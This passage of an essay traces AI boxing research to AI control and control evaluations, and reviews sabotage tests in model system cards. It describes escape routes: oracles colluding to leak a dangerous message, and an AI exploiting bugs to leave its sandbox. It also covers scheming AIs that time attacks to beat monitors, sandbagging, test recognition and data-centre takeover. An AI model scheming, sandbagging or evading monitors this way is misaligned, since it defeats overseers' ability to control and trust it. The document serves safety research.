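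More basically, the design assumes that the oracle cares only about this reward. An oracle that wanted to escape for its own reasons could ignore its score and put the persuasive message into every answer. The counterfactual oracle therefore depends on developers having given the AI the right motive, an assumption that control researchers try to avoid.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

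The other design by Armstrong and O'Rourke is a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. The answer that would free it is not on the list. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 1,024 answers carries at most ten.

The operators can write the list by hand, or they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow every shorter one. Suppose they are confident that no message of up to five bits can do harm, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits of the ten-bit answer and another for the last five, so that each oracle has only 32 options, all of which they consider safe.

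Together, however, the oracles can send any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 ten-bit messages, and nobody has established that those are safe. If the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle does best by answering correctly. If the operators can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message and both could benefit from the escape.

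A single oracle could do the same over a series of questions if it optimized for later rewards. The design therefore assumes that the oracle's reward is "episodic", so that it optimizes only for the current question. An oracle that planned across a thousand yes-or-no answers could send 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, so its channel would no longer be narrow.

People read every answer, so they can judge the results directly. If the oracle is asked which of 32 shares will do best next week, its reward can be (32 − r) / 31, where r is the chosen share's rank at the end of the week. The best share earns 1, the third best about 0.94 and the worst 0. But if investors rush to buy whatever the oracle names, the oracle can make a mediocre share come first by naming it. The design works well only for questions whose best answer does not depend on the answer given.

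Some questions require an extra comparison. If an oracle picks the most promising of several research projects, its operators can't tell from that project alone how good the choice was. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested also funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two results. This makes the question answerable, but the operators have to pay for a project they had no particular reason to fund.

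As with the chemist's list of compounds, the oracle can't suggest anything that people left off. In exchange, the operators get some protection that doesn't depend on the oracle's motives. If every answer on the list really is harmless, a single answer is safe even from an oracle that is trying to escape. Over many answers, the operators have to trust its motives again or count the bits of information it has sent.

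### What a container has to do

The oracle designs assume a perfect box. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues asked what it would take to build one for testing AGI. They started from the problem that developers need to test an AI to find out whether it is dangerous, but the tests may themselves be dangerous.

Their example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have used bugs in a Mario game to run their own code on the console. A capable AI might do the same and set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field. If the surrounding software could register an even higher score, the AI would have a reason to look for bugs in the computer that runs the game. It could break out of both systems this way without being hostile to people.

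They set six requirements for a container:

- The AI has no unintended channels, including radio interference and deleted files that remain on a disk.
- It cannot alter its logs or what developers see when they inspect it.
- Automatic checks can shut it down, and it can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
- Developers can repeat a test on the same inputs and get the same result.
- They can restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
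- Tests that run at the same time cannot communicate with one another.

Lampson's rules already covered many of the list's requirements for channels, clean hardware and separate tests. The requirements for logs, checks and repeatability go further because they protect the test results. Lampson's customer only wanted to keep data private, but someone testing an AI also has to know what it actually did.

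No software available in 2016 met all six. In a longer paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) reported that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. Graphics processors were a particular problem because AI developers rely on them heavily, but the software that runs them is complicated and needs deep access to the machine.

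They proposed combining several imperfect barriers. If three barriers each have a 10% chance of failing against a certain AI, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If the same skill defeats all three, that chance stays close to 10%. They therefore wanted different kinds of barriers, with detectors between them so that developers could shut the AI down after it broke through one barrier and before it reached the next.

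A technical tripwire reacts to how the program runs, for instance if the AI modifies its own code. A semantic tripwire, which is harder to build, reacts to the content of the AI's plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers. The guidelines recommended starting with technical tripwires because nobody yet knew which algorithms an AGI would use or how to find a plan inside them. They also warned that developers might switch off a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms.

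Another possible barrier, which Chalmers had also considered, is to keep the AI from learning about people. The 2017 paper raises the further difficulty that researchers who hope to teach an AI what people value have to show it a great deal about them, and much of that material would also help it manipulate them. The paper does not resolve this conflict.

### Building imperfect containers early

Earlier work on boxing had mostly assumed a superintelligent prisoner, which made only the heaviest measures seem worth having. Babcock and colleagues gave examples for all three of their levels of containment and considered who would put up with each:

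| Level | Examples | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines | Teams that do not expect to produce AGI soon |
| Medium | Independent live supervision tested in drills; erasing what the AI learns about its researchers between runs | Teams that know they may have human-level AI |
| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers; running the AI in encrypted form; a very inaccessible data centre | Few teams with competitors, since it would make them fall behind |

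They expected light containment to fail against a superintelligence, but thought it could reduce the risk from weaker systems and would help a team whose AI turned out to be more capable than expected. Such a team needs a box that is already in place, so it has to be one that people will use before they see a need for it.

Like the critics of boxing, the 2017 paper said containment was no long-term solution. It described containment as a tool for developing AIs with safer aims and AIs that would let people correct them.

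They argued that work should start immediately because secure software takes years of use and outside review to mature, and AGI might arrive sooner than expected. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Some improvements would also require changes to widely used software and standards, which take a long time. They thought it would be too late to start once AGI was obviously close.

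Early containment work may suit the wrong kind of AI. The guidelines had to allow for an AGI built by a company or a university with unknown methods, so they offered little on semantic tripwires. Work on basic security is less likely to be wasted, because developers need logs that an AI can't alter, whatever algorithms it uses. A weak container could also make a team overconfident, and the guidelines were meant to limit this risk by telling developers which level of containment suited which level of AI.

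Neither paper describes a finished container, though the 2017 guidelines propose a prototype. Lampson offered what he called a plausibility argument, and Alfonseca and his co-authors offered a proof. The only AI trained in any of this work was Armstrong and O'Rourke's 128-neuron network, which could not plan or persuade. None of these researchers tested a capable model, so control researchers began their experiments on such models with requirements and designs to draw on, but no measurements of how well a box contains them.

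## How control restated the boxing problem

The researchers who named AI control say they came to the idea after two other lines of research disappointed them, rather than through the previous fifty years of work on containment.

### Redwood Research before control

Redwood Research began its work on AI safety in mid-2021 with six or seven staff. Shlegeris runs Redwood, and Greenblatt started working there around December 2021. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, they express a good deal of regret about its early years.

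Redwood's first project was a classifier, a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. A language model continued snippets of fan fiction, and the classifier had to stop any continuation that described an injury. Injuries stood in for anything a developer might want a model never to do. Redwood hired contractors to look for text that would fool the classifier, then used what they found to make it somewhat harder to fool. Redwood's first write-up overstated the results, and the staff later published an apology and a more cautious account.

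In late 2021, Redwood divided its efforts between this kind of adversarial training and interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. Greenblatt tried to work out how very small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He found many minor rules that added to and subtracted from one another, and no simple way to write them down. Shlegeris led work on a method for scoring explanations of what a network does. His team used it to score other researchers' earlier explanations, and the results were unimpressive. By December 2022, Shlegeris doubted that interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort.

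They spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where seeing inside a model would give developers a clear advantage. In two of these projects, the simplest methods worked best.

For years, Shlegeris had given talks on what a company should do if it had to build very powerful AI immediately and was willing to make some sacrifices for safety. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, whose writing on scheming Redwood later cited, asked him and Greenblatt to spend the last 20 minutes of a meeting on that question. Greenblatt then set out to work on it for two weeks and ended up spending about two months. He noticed that almost every promising method they could state clearly either stopped the AI from doing something, detected the AI doing it, or set up checks and balances. None of them gave the AI the right goals. Shlegeris and Greenblatt grouped these methods together as control. Two or three people then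 did the research for the first control paper in about four months.

This is the founders' recollection from 2025 and may be tidier than what happened, but it fits their later work. Control research kept the fan-fiction project's hired attackers and made little use of interpretability. Redwood Research wanted control evaluations to avoid assumptions about a model's internal structure.

### The founding argument

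Redwood's case for control, which it set out in the 2023 paper and the 2024 essay, has four main premises:

1. The first AIs capable enough to be very useful may be scheming, and their developers won't be able to rule it out.
2. These AIs won't yet be superintelligent, so a careful developer can stop them from causing a catastrophe.
3. The developer can check this by testing its safeguards against the AIs' abilities.
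4. The AIs' work can reduce the danger from the more powerful AIs that come later.

If all four are true, a developer can get useful work from AIs it doesn't trust, including research on how to build AIs it can trust.

The only way Redwood Research knew to rule out scheming with confidence was to show that a model wasn't capable of it. A very useful model would fail that test. To speed up safety research, it would need to plan, write software and understand its own situation, and those skills would also help it survive on its own and gain power. Shlegeris later told Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he would be surprised if developers could get the probability of scheming below 5% by the time it mattered. He also thought they might use the AIs anyway, for instance because a more careless competitor wasn't slowing down.

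Redwood Research expected something short of superintelligence, reasoning that an AI far beyond people at everything would have had a weaker predecessor that was already very useful. An AI might still be far beyond people at one dangerous skill, such as hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results. Redwood called this a serious concern but thought it unlikely, as long as developers didn't train AIs much harder on these skills than on their main tasks. It admitted that it based this expectation on only a few models. Hacking looks like the most likely exception, because programming is one of the main tasks.

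Redwood's picture of the AI's position is nearly the reverse of Vinge's. Vinge's prisoner had years to think between messages. Redwood's AI can't be sure what day it is or whether it is being tested. It may have little time to think before acting, and if someone notices a failed attempt, it may not get another. The people guarding it can prepare for months and try out their defences repeatedly.

The difference in speed is also smaller. In a scenario that Shlegeris described to Wiblin, an AI company has about 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest AI, each running about 16 times as fast as a person. Each copy has about 16 minutes to think for every minute that passes outside, compared with almost two years for Vinge's prisoner. But together the copies do as much thinking as 1.6 million people, or 1,600 for every member of staff. The guards' advantage therefore depends heavily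 on preventing the copies from coordinating.

Greenblatt told Filan (2024), in episode 27 of the podcast AXRP, that the testers in a control evaluation should look for the best attack open to the AI rather than guess what an evil AI would think of. Cryptographers similarly ask what the best attack on a code would be, regardless of how the people likely to attack it usually behave.

If the tests indicated that the chance that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe was below 1%, Redwood Research would guess that the true figure was more like 5% to 20%, because the testers might have missed an attack or underestimated the model. If there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, the total risk is 1% to 4%, compared with less than 0.2% based on the tests alone.

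Redwood used a small calculation to show why developers might not need anything more powerful than these early AIs. Suppose that a company would need 30 years of research, without help from AI, to make all earlier work obsolete. Setting up the safeguards takes three months, and the AIs then speed up research 30 times:

3 months + (30 years / 30) = 1 year and 3 months

AIs that sped up research 3,000 times would finish the research in a few days, but the company would still need three months to set up the safeguards. So making the AIs a hundred times faster would save only about a year and might make them much more dangerous.

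Redwood expected the leading developers to be one to three years ahead of the rest, which would leave enough time in this example. If the AIs sped up research only 10 times, the total would be three years and three months, and the lead would run out first. Redwood also warned that a company building more powerful AI as fast as possible might have AI it couldn't control less than a year after its first very useful AI. The plan therefore needs the leading companies to hold back for a while, which safeguards on an AI can't make them do.

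People outside Redwood soon adopted the idea. In March 2024, two months after the essay, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) listed four arguments a developer could make for an AI's safety: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, the control measures are strong enough, the AI is trustworthy, or the developer can defer to credible AI advisers. The group wasn't entirely independent of Redwood, which had thanked Clymer for his comments on its essay. But *Safety Cases* treated control as a separate reason to consider an AI safe, and boxing had rarely been treated that way since Chalmers.

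### What changed from the box

Pablo, Leo and Gertler (2020) write in an entry for the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki that boxing an AI has to "minimize its interaction with the outside world". By that definition, control isn't boxing, because a company that wants an AI to do its research has to let the AI run code, read results and talk to staff.

Filan asked Shlegeris and Greenblatt about the resemblance, recalling that people in AI safety had talked a lot about boxing ten years earlier. Greenblatt replied that in some sense you could "just rename" control to boxing. But he thought "boxing" was a much worse name because it suggests only restrictions on the AI, and he also wanted people to observe the AI in a wide range of situations and weaker AIs to monitor it. He thought that people who talk about boxing usually imagine a very powerful AI that is allowed to do almost nothing, whereas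 he imagined one closer to human ability with fairly broad access.

The table compares the two approaches in their usual forms.

| | Boxing | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| System assumed | Usually a superintelligence | An AI closer to human ability that may be scheming |
| Standard of success | The AI never gets out | Someone catches the AI before it causes a catastrophe, or it never causes one |
| Who guards | People, with physical barriers and automatic tripwires | Mostly other AIs, which refer suspicious actions to people |
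| What is restricted | Nearly all contact with the outside world | The most dangerous actions and the most sensitive systems |
| Kind of evidence | Thought experiments, role-plays, proofs and security engineering | Experiments in which testers attack the safeguards using real models |

Some earlier work has features of both boxing and control. Babcock and his co-authors, for example, wanted a container for testing AIs of unknown ability, with reliable logs and live supervision.

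The new standard of success makes a large difference to how good the safeguards have to be. Redwood Research counts it as a win if the developer catches the AI in the act, because everyone then knows that the problem is real and the company is much more likely to shut the AI down. Suppose that each attempt to cause a catastrophe has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of discovery, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. If nobody acts on the discoveries, an AI that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If the company stops using the AI the first time it catches it, the chance that the AI succeeds before then is

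1% / (1% + 50%) ≈ 2%

no matter how many times it tries. A permanent box with a 1% failure rate would be useless, but a company that responds to failed attempts can limit the total risk to about 2%.

These numbers are invented, and a patient AI would wait for an opportunity with better odds. The company also has to stop. Greenblatt told Filan he hoped the discovery would lead the world to investigate carefully before anyone resumed building powerful AI, but conceded this might be too optimistic.

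Control also can't rely on a guard like Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, who read every message, because people can't read everything that thousands of AIs do. Greenblatt gave the example of people checking 1% of an AI's actions. If they choose the actions at random and recognise the bad ones, an AI that misbehaves 500 times has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice, but an AI that needs only one disastrous action has a 99% chance of escaping notice. Random checks therefore help against what Shlegeris and Wiblin call chronic problems, such as an AI that keeps doing slightly bad research, but do little against acute ones, such as an attack on the company's data centre.

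Dealing with acute problems requires checking every action. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model does the checking, while in untrusted monitoring another copy of the capable model does it and the developer takes precautions against collusion. Redwood Research's confidence depends largely on having a reasonably capable model that it trusts. Redwood said it would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, were colluding against its developers.

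Boxing's critics mostly worried about escape. Shlegeris told Wiblin that there are reasons to worry more about an AI that stays inside the company and takes over the data centre. An escaped AI would have no money and perhaps enough computing power to run ten copies of itself. Inside the company, it would have enough to run 100,000, and it might also be able to tamper with the training of later models. Preventing escape does not protect against this. Shlegeris still wants companies to guarantee that an AI's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) never leave their servers, and that part of control is boxing in the ordinary sense.

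Calling control a "revival" of boxing is largely accurate if it means that the two have the same aim. In *AI Control*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Shlegeris (2024) describes control as reducing the risk of catastrophe "by assuming misalignment". Armstrong and O'Rourke had made a similarly pessimistic assumption when they supposed that their oracle would say whatever set it free. Both groups wanted to keep people safe from an AI with bad goals. Control researchers have narrowed this aim to AIs of limited ability, and they expect far more work from those AIs than anyone expected from an oracle.

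### How much of the method was new

The narrowing had begun well before Redwood existed. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues suggested that a box might still be useful for more limited AGIs, citing the container guidelines that Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy had published in 2017. Chalmers had said something similar in 2010. Redwood explained why the limited AIs were worth the trouble. Their work could help people prepare for the stronger ones, an idea that Everitt and colleagues had covered in half a sentence.

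Just before their passage on boxing, Everitt and colleagues described an early system similar to the AI monitor. A standard game-playing AI makes about a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. In a 2017 experiment, Saunders and his co-authors used a person's examples to train a second neural network to recognise catastrophic actions. This network could override the AI whenever it classified an action as too dangerous. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones.

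The game-playing AI was clumsy but wasn't trying to fool the network watching it, so the experiment can't show how such a monitor would cope with a scheming model. Everitt and his co-authors did not connect the monitor with the box either. Someone who had connected them in 2018 would have had several of the main parts of control: an AI of limited ability, partial restrictions, and a second AI with the power to intervene. They would still have needed to ask what happens when the first AI tries to get past the second, and to run the experiment.

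In 2023, Gavin, one of the compilers of a long list of AI safety agendas, summarised an entry called "Safety scaffolds" as "Soft boxing" and listed it as the same initiative as Redwood's control evaluations. Programmers were already wrapping language models in extra software to make them more capable, and he pointed out that they could also add layers of security, such as detectors, filters and "trusted dumb agents". He reasoned that an AI would have to beat every layer to take over, so people would be more likely to catch it. He added that many people were already doing this in practice, while Redwood was the group turning it into a public agenda.

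The label fits the layers, which resemble the combined barriers that Babcock and Turchin recommended. "Soft" also fits, since most of these layers inspect what the AI does and leave the channel open. But Gavin was sorting dozens of agendas and warned that the list probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. In the same document, he named boxing separately as one of a dozen imperfect techniques that the field would probably throw together, and he used "Shlegeris v1" as one name for the whole mixture. His label is good evidence that control looked like boxing to someone who knew the field, but it doesn't show that Redwood got the idea from boxing.

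Control researchers have also returned to something very like Chalmers's simulated world. Greenblatt suggested to Filan that after catching an AI trying to escape, a developer could let it carry on in a sandbox as if it had succeeded, and watch what it did next. Chalmers would have watched an AI to decide whether to release it, which left his plan open to Bostrom's objection about the treacherous turn. Greenblatt's version avoids much of that objection because the AI has already been caught trying to escape, though it might still realise that the outside world it sees is fake.

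"Revival" is about half right as a description of control's methods. The restrictions, the layers and the simulated worlds all have close precedents in the boxing literature. The idea of an AI monitor also resembles an older one, but Everitt and his co-authors found that one in research on accidents. The control evaluation has the best claim to be new. In January 2024, Redwood Research said it knew of no research apart from its own paper that had explicitly demonstrated one. The 2016 container paper had proposed mock escapes with a human playing the AI, which is far from running an experiment on a capable model.

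### The evidence for descent

Shlegeris very probably knew about boxing long before he worked on control. He and Greenblatt mention that he was reading LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, in about 2010, and that he later did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Greenblatt had a ready answer when Filan raised the comparison with boxing. But he and Shlegeris don't mention boxing in their account of how control began, from Cotra's question to the first paper.

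That silence is only weak evidence, because people forget where they first met an idea and don't usually list their sources on a podcast. The acknowledgements in the 2024 essay are slightly stronger evidence. Redwood Research thanked 29 people by name, but not Chalmers, Armstrong, Yampolskiy, Babcock or any of their co-authors on the boxing papers. For the idea of scheming, it cited Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and it noted that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had described nearly the same thing in 2019 as "deceptive alignment". Shlegeris also says that he and Greenblatt learned to think about the subject in large part from the blog archives of Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher.

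Redwood's starting point for control may have come indirectly from an objection to boxing. Bostrom had used the treacherous turn, which is very close to what Redwood calls scheming, to explain why good behaviour in a box proves little. Shlegeris later gave Filan much the same reasoning, which he called a classic set of arguments, to explain why alignment is so hard to verify. He concluded that developers should assume the worst and make themselves safe anyway.

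Computer security is a much better documented source of control's ideas. Redwood Research compared scheming models to compromised employees and pointed to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that protects large sums from determined thieves because its staff keep looking for weaknesses. The rule that an AI's weights must never leave the company's servers follows the same tradition, in which engineers choose a few properties that must always hold and then try to break them.

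Shlegeris sees a limit to the comparison between AIs and employees. He told Wiblin that probably less than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so an employee who reviews a colleague's sensitive action is very unlikely to be a spy too. Copies of one AI are probably either all scheming or all loyal, so a second copy is a much less reliable reviewer than a second employee.

In other ways an AI is easier to guard against than a spy. Spies can talk to their handlers after work, while the company controls almost everything that reaches an AI. The company can also set traps for an AI repeatedly. If the AI falls for one, the company learns something about every copy, whereas it learns almost nothing about its other employees from catching one spy.

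Boxing researchers had borrowed from computer security too, so the resemblance between boxing and control could come from this shared source. The claim that control descends from boxing is the weakest of the three, and nobody has documented a direct link. "Rediscovery" describes the history better, at least for the parts the two approaches share.

Wiblin credits Redwood with "a bit of a renaissance" in control itself, not boxing. His impression was that people had neglected control because holding out against so many capable AIs seemed hopeless. Redwood's 2024 essay gives a related reason. Newcomers to the field often proposed something like control but ignored the possibility that the AIs would collude and evade detection, so more experienced people dismissed the idea.

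Shlegeris gave Wiblin two further reasons for the change. While advanced AI seemed anywhere from ten to fifty years away, it made sense to think about the endpoint, superintelligence. Once it seemed possible within two to seven years, people had more reason to think about the AIs that would come first. Many had also hoped that strict regulation or the companies' own caution would keep dangerous AIs out of use, but they had come to expect less of both. Shlegeris did not think the overall danger had necessarily grown. He thought the risk from misaligned AI might even be lower than it had seemed ten years earlier, but that people would put less effort into preventing it.

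## What control evaluations measure and what they can show

Redwood's argument for control depends on developers being able to test their safeguards before relying on them. A control evaluation tests the safeguards in two parts, one for usefulness and one for safety.

### How the experiment works

Suppose a company wants an AI to fix bugs in its software. The evaluators first define the failure they want to rule out, such as the AI sending secret files outside the company unnoticed. They then give the AI the same 1,000 ordinary bugs to fix with and without the safeguards. If it fixes 800 without them and 760 with them, the company keeps 95% of the AI's useful work.

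To measure safety, a red team (people who attack a system to test it) takes charge of the AI and tries to make it cause the failure. The evaluators count how often the red team succeeds without anyone catching it.

A control evaluation needs to measure both safety and usefulness, because a safeguard that blocked every action would get a perfect score against the red team, and an AI with no safeguards would lose none of its usefulness. Both measurements also need to use the same safeguard settings. Otherwise a company could report the safety of a strict monitor together with the usefulness of a lenient one. In its first control paper, Redwood Research reported that several techniques substantially improved safety without a substantial loss of performance.

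Redwood describes control evaluations as a generalisation of an older kind of test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had investigated whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Such a test in effect measures what an AI could do if the developer had no safeguards. If the AI fails even then, the developer doesn't need to test further. If it succeeds, the developer needs to know whether it could still do so with the safeguards on.

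### Why evaluators test ability

A control evaluation estimates what would happen if an AI tried to get past its safeguards. The red team supplies the intent to misbehave. An AI that beats the safeguards in 5% of attempts won't necessarily misbehave 5% of the time, and an aligned one wouldn't try at all.

Evaluators can also test an AI's propensity for sabotage by letting it act as it chooses and watching what it does. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of several Claude models in 297 scenarios, where each model worked alone as a research agent inside an AI company. None spontaneously sabotaged the research. In a second test, the evaluators gave each model the beginning of a sabotage attempt written by another model, to see whether it would continue. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

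UK AISI later repeated the second test for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 *System Card* (2026). This time Mythos Preview carried on 1.7% of the time and Opus 4.7 0.8%, so the gap between them had mostly disappeared. UK AISI used new methods to make the scenarios realistic, and it tested the released models instead of the pre-release versions used in the earlier round. Either change might explain the different results. A measure of propensity that changes this much between rounds is a poor basis for a safety guarantee.

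More test runs wouldn't reveal a scheming model, because it would behave well in those too. When evaluators test ability instead, one success shows that the AI can do the task. They can also help it by telling it exactly what to aim for, training it on the task and letting people plan the attack. If it still fails, they have learned something they could not have learned from good behaviour, although the AI might have failed on purpose.

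### What 300 clean trials allow

Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the red team fails in all n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability of success per trial, p, is about 3/n. If p were any higher than this bound, the red team would have had at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

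A rate of 1% per attempt allows about 100 successes if the company uses the AI 10,000 times and the AI attacks every time. The table shows how many clean trials would support a stronger claim.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound per attempt | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | Almost 100% |
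| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 1% |

Few red teams could make three million serious attempts, but a company needs far fewer if it stops using the AI the first time it catches an attack. Redwood counts a caught AI as a win, so the evaluators only need to estimate the chance that the AI succeeds before someone catches it. Suppose the safeguards caught 270 of the 300 attempts and the other 30 failed without anyone noticing. The evaluators can ignore those 30, because the AI neither succeeded nor got caught. It was caught in all of the other 270, which gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the chance that it succeeds first. The bound is the same whether the company uses the AI 100 times or 10,000 times.

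Both calculations assume that attacks in real use resemble the attacks in the test, with the same independent chance of success each time. But a scheming AI would choose when to attack. Suppose the safeguards always fail on one type of task, which makes up one in every 1,000, and never fail on any other. A red team that attacks on 300 randomly chosen tasks has a 74% chance of missing the weakness altogether. In 10,000 uses, the AI will meet such a task about ten times. If it can recognise the weakness, it will do honest work until then, giving no one a reason to stop it. Its first attack will then succeed, even though the safeguards' average failure rate is below 1%.

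Copies of the AI make this worse. If one copy can find a weakness, the others probably can too, so they can't be treated as independent opponents.

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a related danger, a model that misbehaves so rarely that a small sample misses it. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, 300 ordinary trials have a 3% chance of revealing it. A control evaluation avoids this problem by making the AI attack in every trial. The red team can also search for the task most vulnerable to attack, which is why Greenblatt wanted testers to look for the best available attack. The 1% bound then applies to the best attacks the red team found, and its usefulness depends on whether the AI could find a better one.

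### Four ways the tests can mislead

Testers may fail to draw out everything an AI can do. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic had this trouble in one of its sabotage tests of the model. The testers got so little out of it that they lost confidence in the result, and they had no other test to replace it. Mowshowitz recommended assuming that future models would have the ability being tested, and being very sceptical of any model that failed, since a model has an incentive to fail.

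An AI may hold back during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can respond by training it on the task and by looking for signs of sandbagging. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities through an automated grader, which flagged 18 as suspicious. In 16 of those, the model had found a way to score more points but didn't use it, writing that this would be cheating or would miss the point of the task. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results, but it called the audit "lightweight". A model good enough at sandbagging wouldn't write its reasons down, so an audit like this could miss it.

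Most control experiments so far have used an ordinary language model as the attacker, guided by a program that people wrote. UK AISI suggests altering the attacking model's weights directly, to make it more like an AI that has bad aims of its own.

A test setting may also differ from the setting where the company will use the AI. UK AISI addresses this with ControlArena, a set of publicly available test environments that closely copy the code and infrastructure of leading AI developers. Human reviewers are harder to copy. Earlier experiments mostly used language models in their place, and nobody knows how well a model represents a person who has already read dozens of alerts that day. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* says that evaluators may need to estimate how accurately people can judge suspicious actions under time pressure.

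The most direct way to make a control evaluation realistic is to attack the real system. According to *ControlConf 2026*, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with substantial access to the company's staff and infrastructure. This removes most of the doubt about realism for the part he tested. However, it requires the company to give an outsider access, and his findings describe the system as it was during those three weeks.

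Results can go out of date in other ways. Aryan Bhatt, a speaker at the same conference, argued that many current techniques would become obsolete or need a lot of adapting if AIs stopped reasoning in human-readable text or kept learning while in use. Asa Cooper Stickland of UK AISI reported that attacks spread over several runs of an AI already beat strong monitors that look at only one run at a time.

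Evaluators can repeat the test whenever the model, its job or its safeguards change, so each result has to hold only until the next test. Repeated testing is expensive, and it works only if companies change their AIs no faster than the red team can attack them. The red team must also be at least as good as the AI at finding attacks, which limits how capable an AI it can test. UK AISI does not expect control methods to work reliably once AIs are so capable that human auditors could not cope without further scientific progress.

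Finally, the AI may recognise that it is being tested. When UK AISI gave Opus 5 pairs of examples, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, it correctly identified which was which 95% of the time. Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In the unprompted sabotage test, Opus 5's output mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs, so evaluators can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test.

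A test of propensity is almost useless if the AI knows it is being tested. This is less of a problem for a control evaluation, because the red team has told the AI to attack. The AI could still use its knowledge to fail on purpose, but this is sandbagging, which evaluators can at least work on through training.

More trials don't help with any of the four. Suppose an evaluation puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% if the AI is scheming, but there's a 10% chance that the evaluators missed something serious, in which case an attack would succeed half the time. The overall risk is

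0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

Three million clean trials would remove almost all of the first term and leave the total at about 5%, the bottom of Redwood's 5% to 20% range. After a few hundred trials, evaluators would therefore usually do better to try a different red team or a more realistic setting than to run more of the same trials.

### Sabotage evaluations in system cards

*ControlConf 2026* reports that Anthropic and Meta have both recently included sabotage evaluations in their system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of new models. Testers tell the model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task at the same time without making a monitor suspicious. The attempt counts as a success only if the model completes the side task and the monitor's suspicion stays below a set threshold.

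Anthropic used two such tests on Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. The first, SHADE-Arena, has 24 long tasks. Under realistic conditions, Opus 5 succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time, somewhat more than earlier Opus models and much less than Mythos Preview. The second is adapted from part of LinuxArena, which Redwood Research developed with the company EquiStamp, and is more like Anthropic's own working environment. Opus 5 succeeded on it less than 1% of the time. It completed the harmful task more often than recent Opus models had, but the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts.

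Anthropic says that the successes were concentrated in a small number of the 24 tasks, so the model's success rate on those tasks was higher than the 4% to 5% average. For example, a model that always succeeded on one task and failed on the other 23 would average 4.2%. If the AI can choose when to act, this is worse than a small chance of success on every task. Anthropic did not publish, alongside these rates, how often the same monitor would interrupt honest work, so readers can't tell how much it would reduce the model's usefulness.

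Anthropic gave its overall conclusion in words, rating the risk from misaligned actions by its models as "very low" but higher than before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 had used the same phrase a month earlier, adding that the risk was higher than for previous Sonnet models. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) first described the risk as "low" in the summary, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text. Anthropic gave no number for either phrase, so a reader can't tell how much the correction changed.

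Anthropic had been more tentative a year earlier. Its *2025 pilot risk report* said the company was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Anthropic did not consider these general points sufficient, so it also examined the most important routes to sabotage individually.

The "very low" risk rating covers the whole situation, and the sabotage tests support only part of it. Anthropic explains that if a model did too well on them, the company could no longer trust the behaviour it had observed or be confident in its monitoring, so it uses the tests to check that the model couldn't have faked its good behaviour. A success rate of 4% to 5% would be a poor result for a developer that assumed its model was hostile and had nothing else to rely on, but it is more reassuring when the developer also has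 evidence, however imperfect, that the model isn't hostile. Mythos Preview did much better than the other models on both tests and Anthropic still rated the risk as very low, so the sabotage scores evidently did not decide the rating by themselves.

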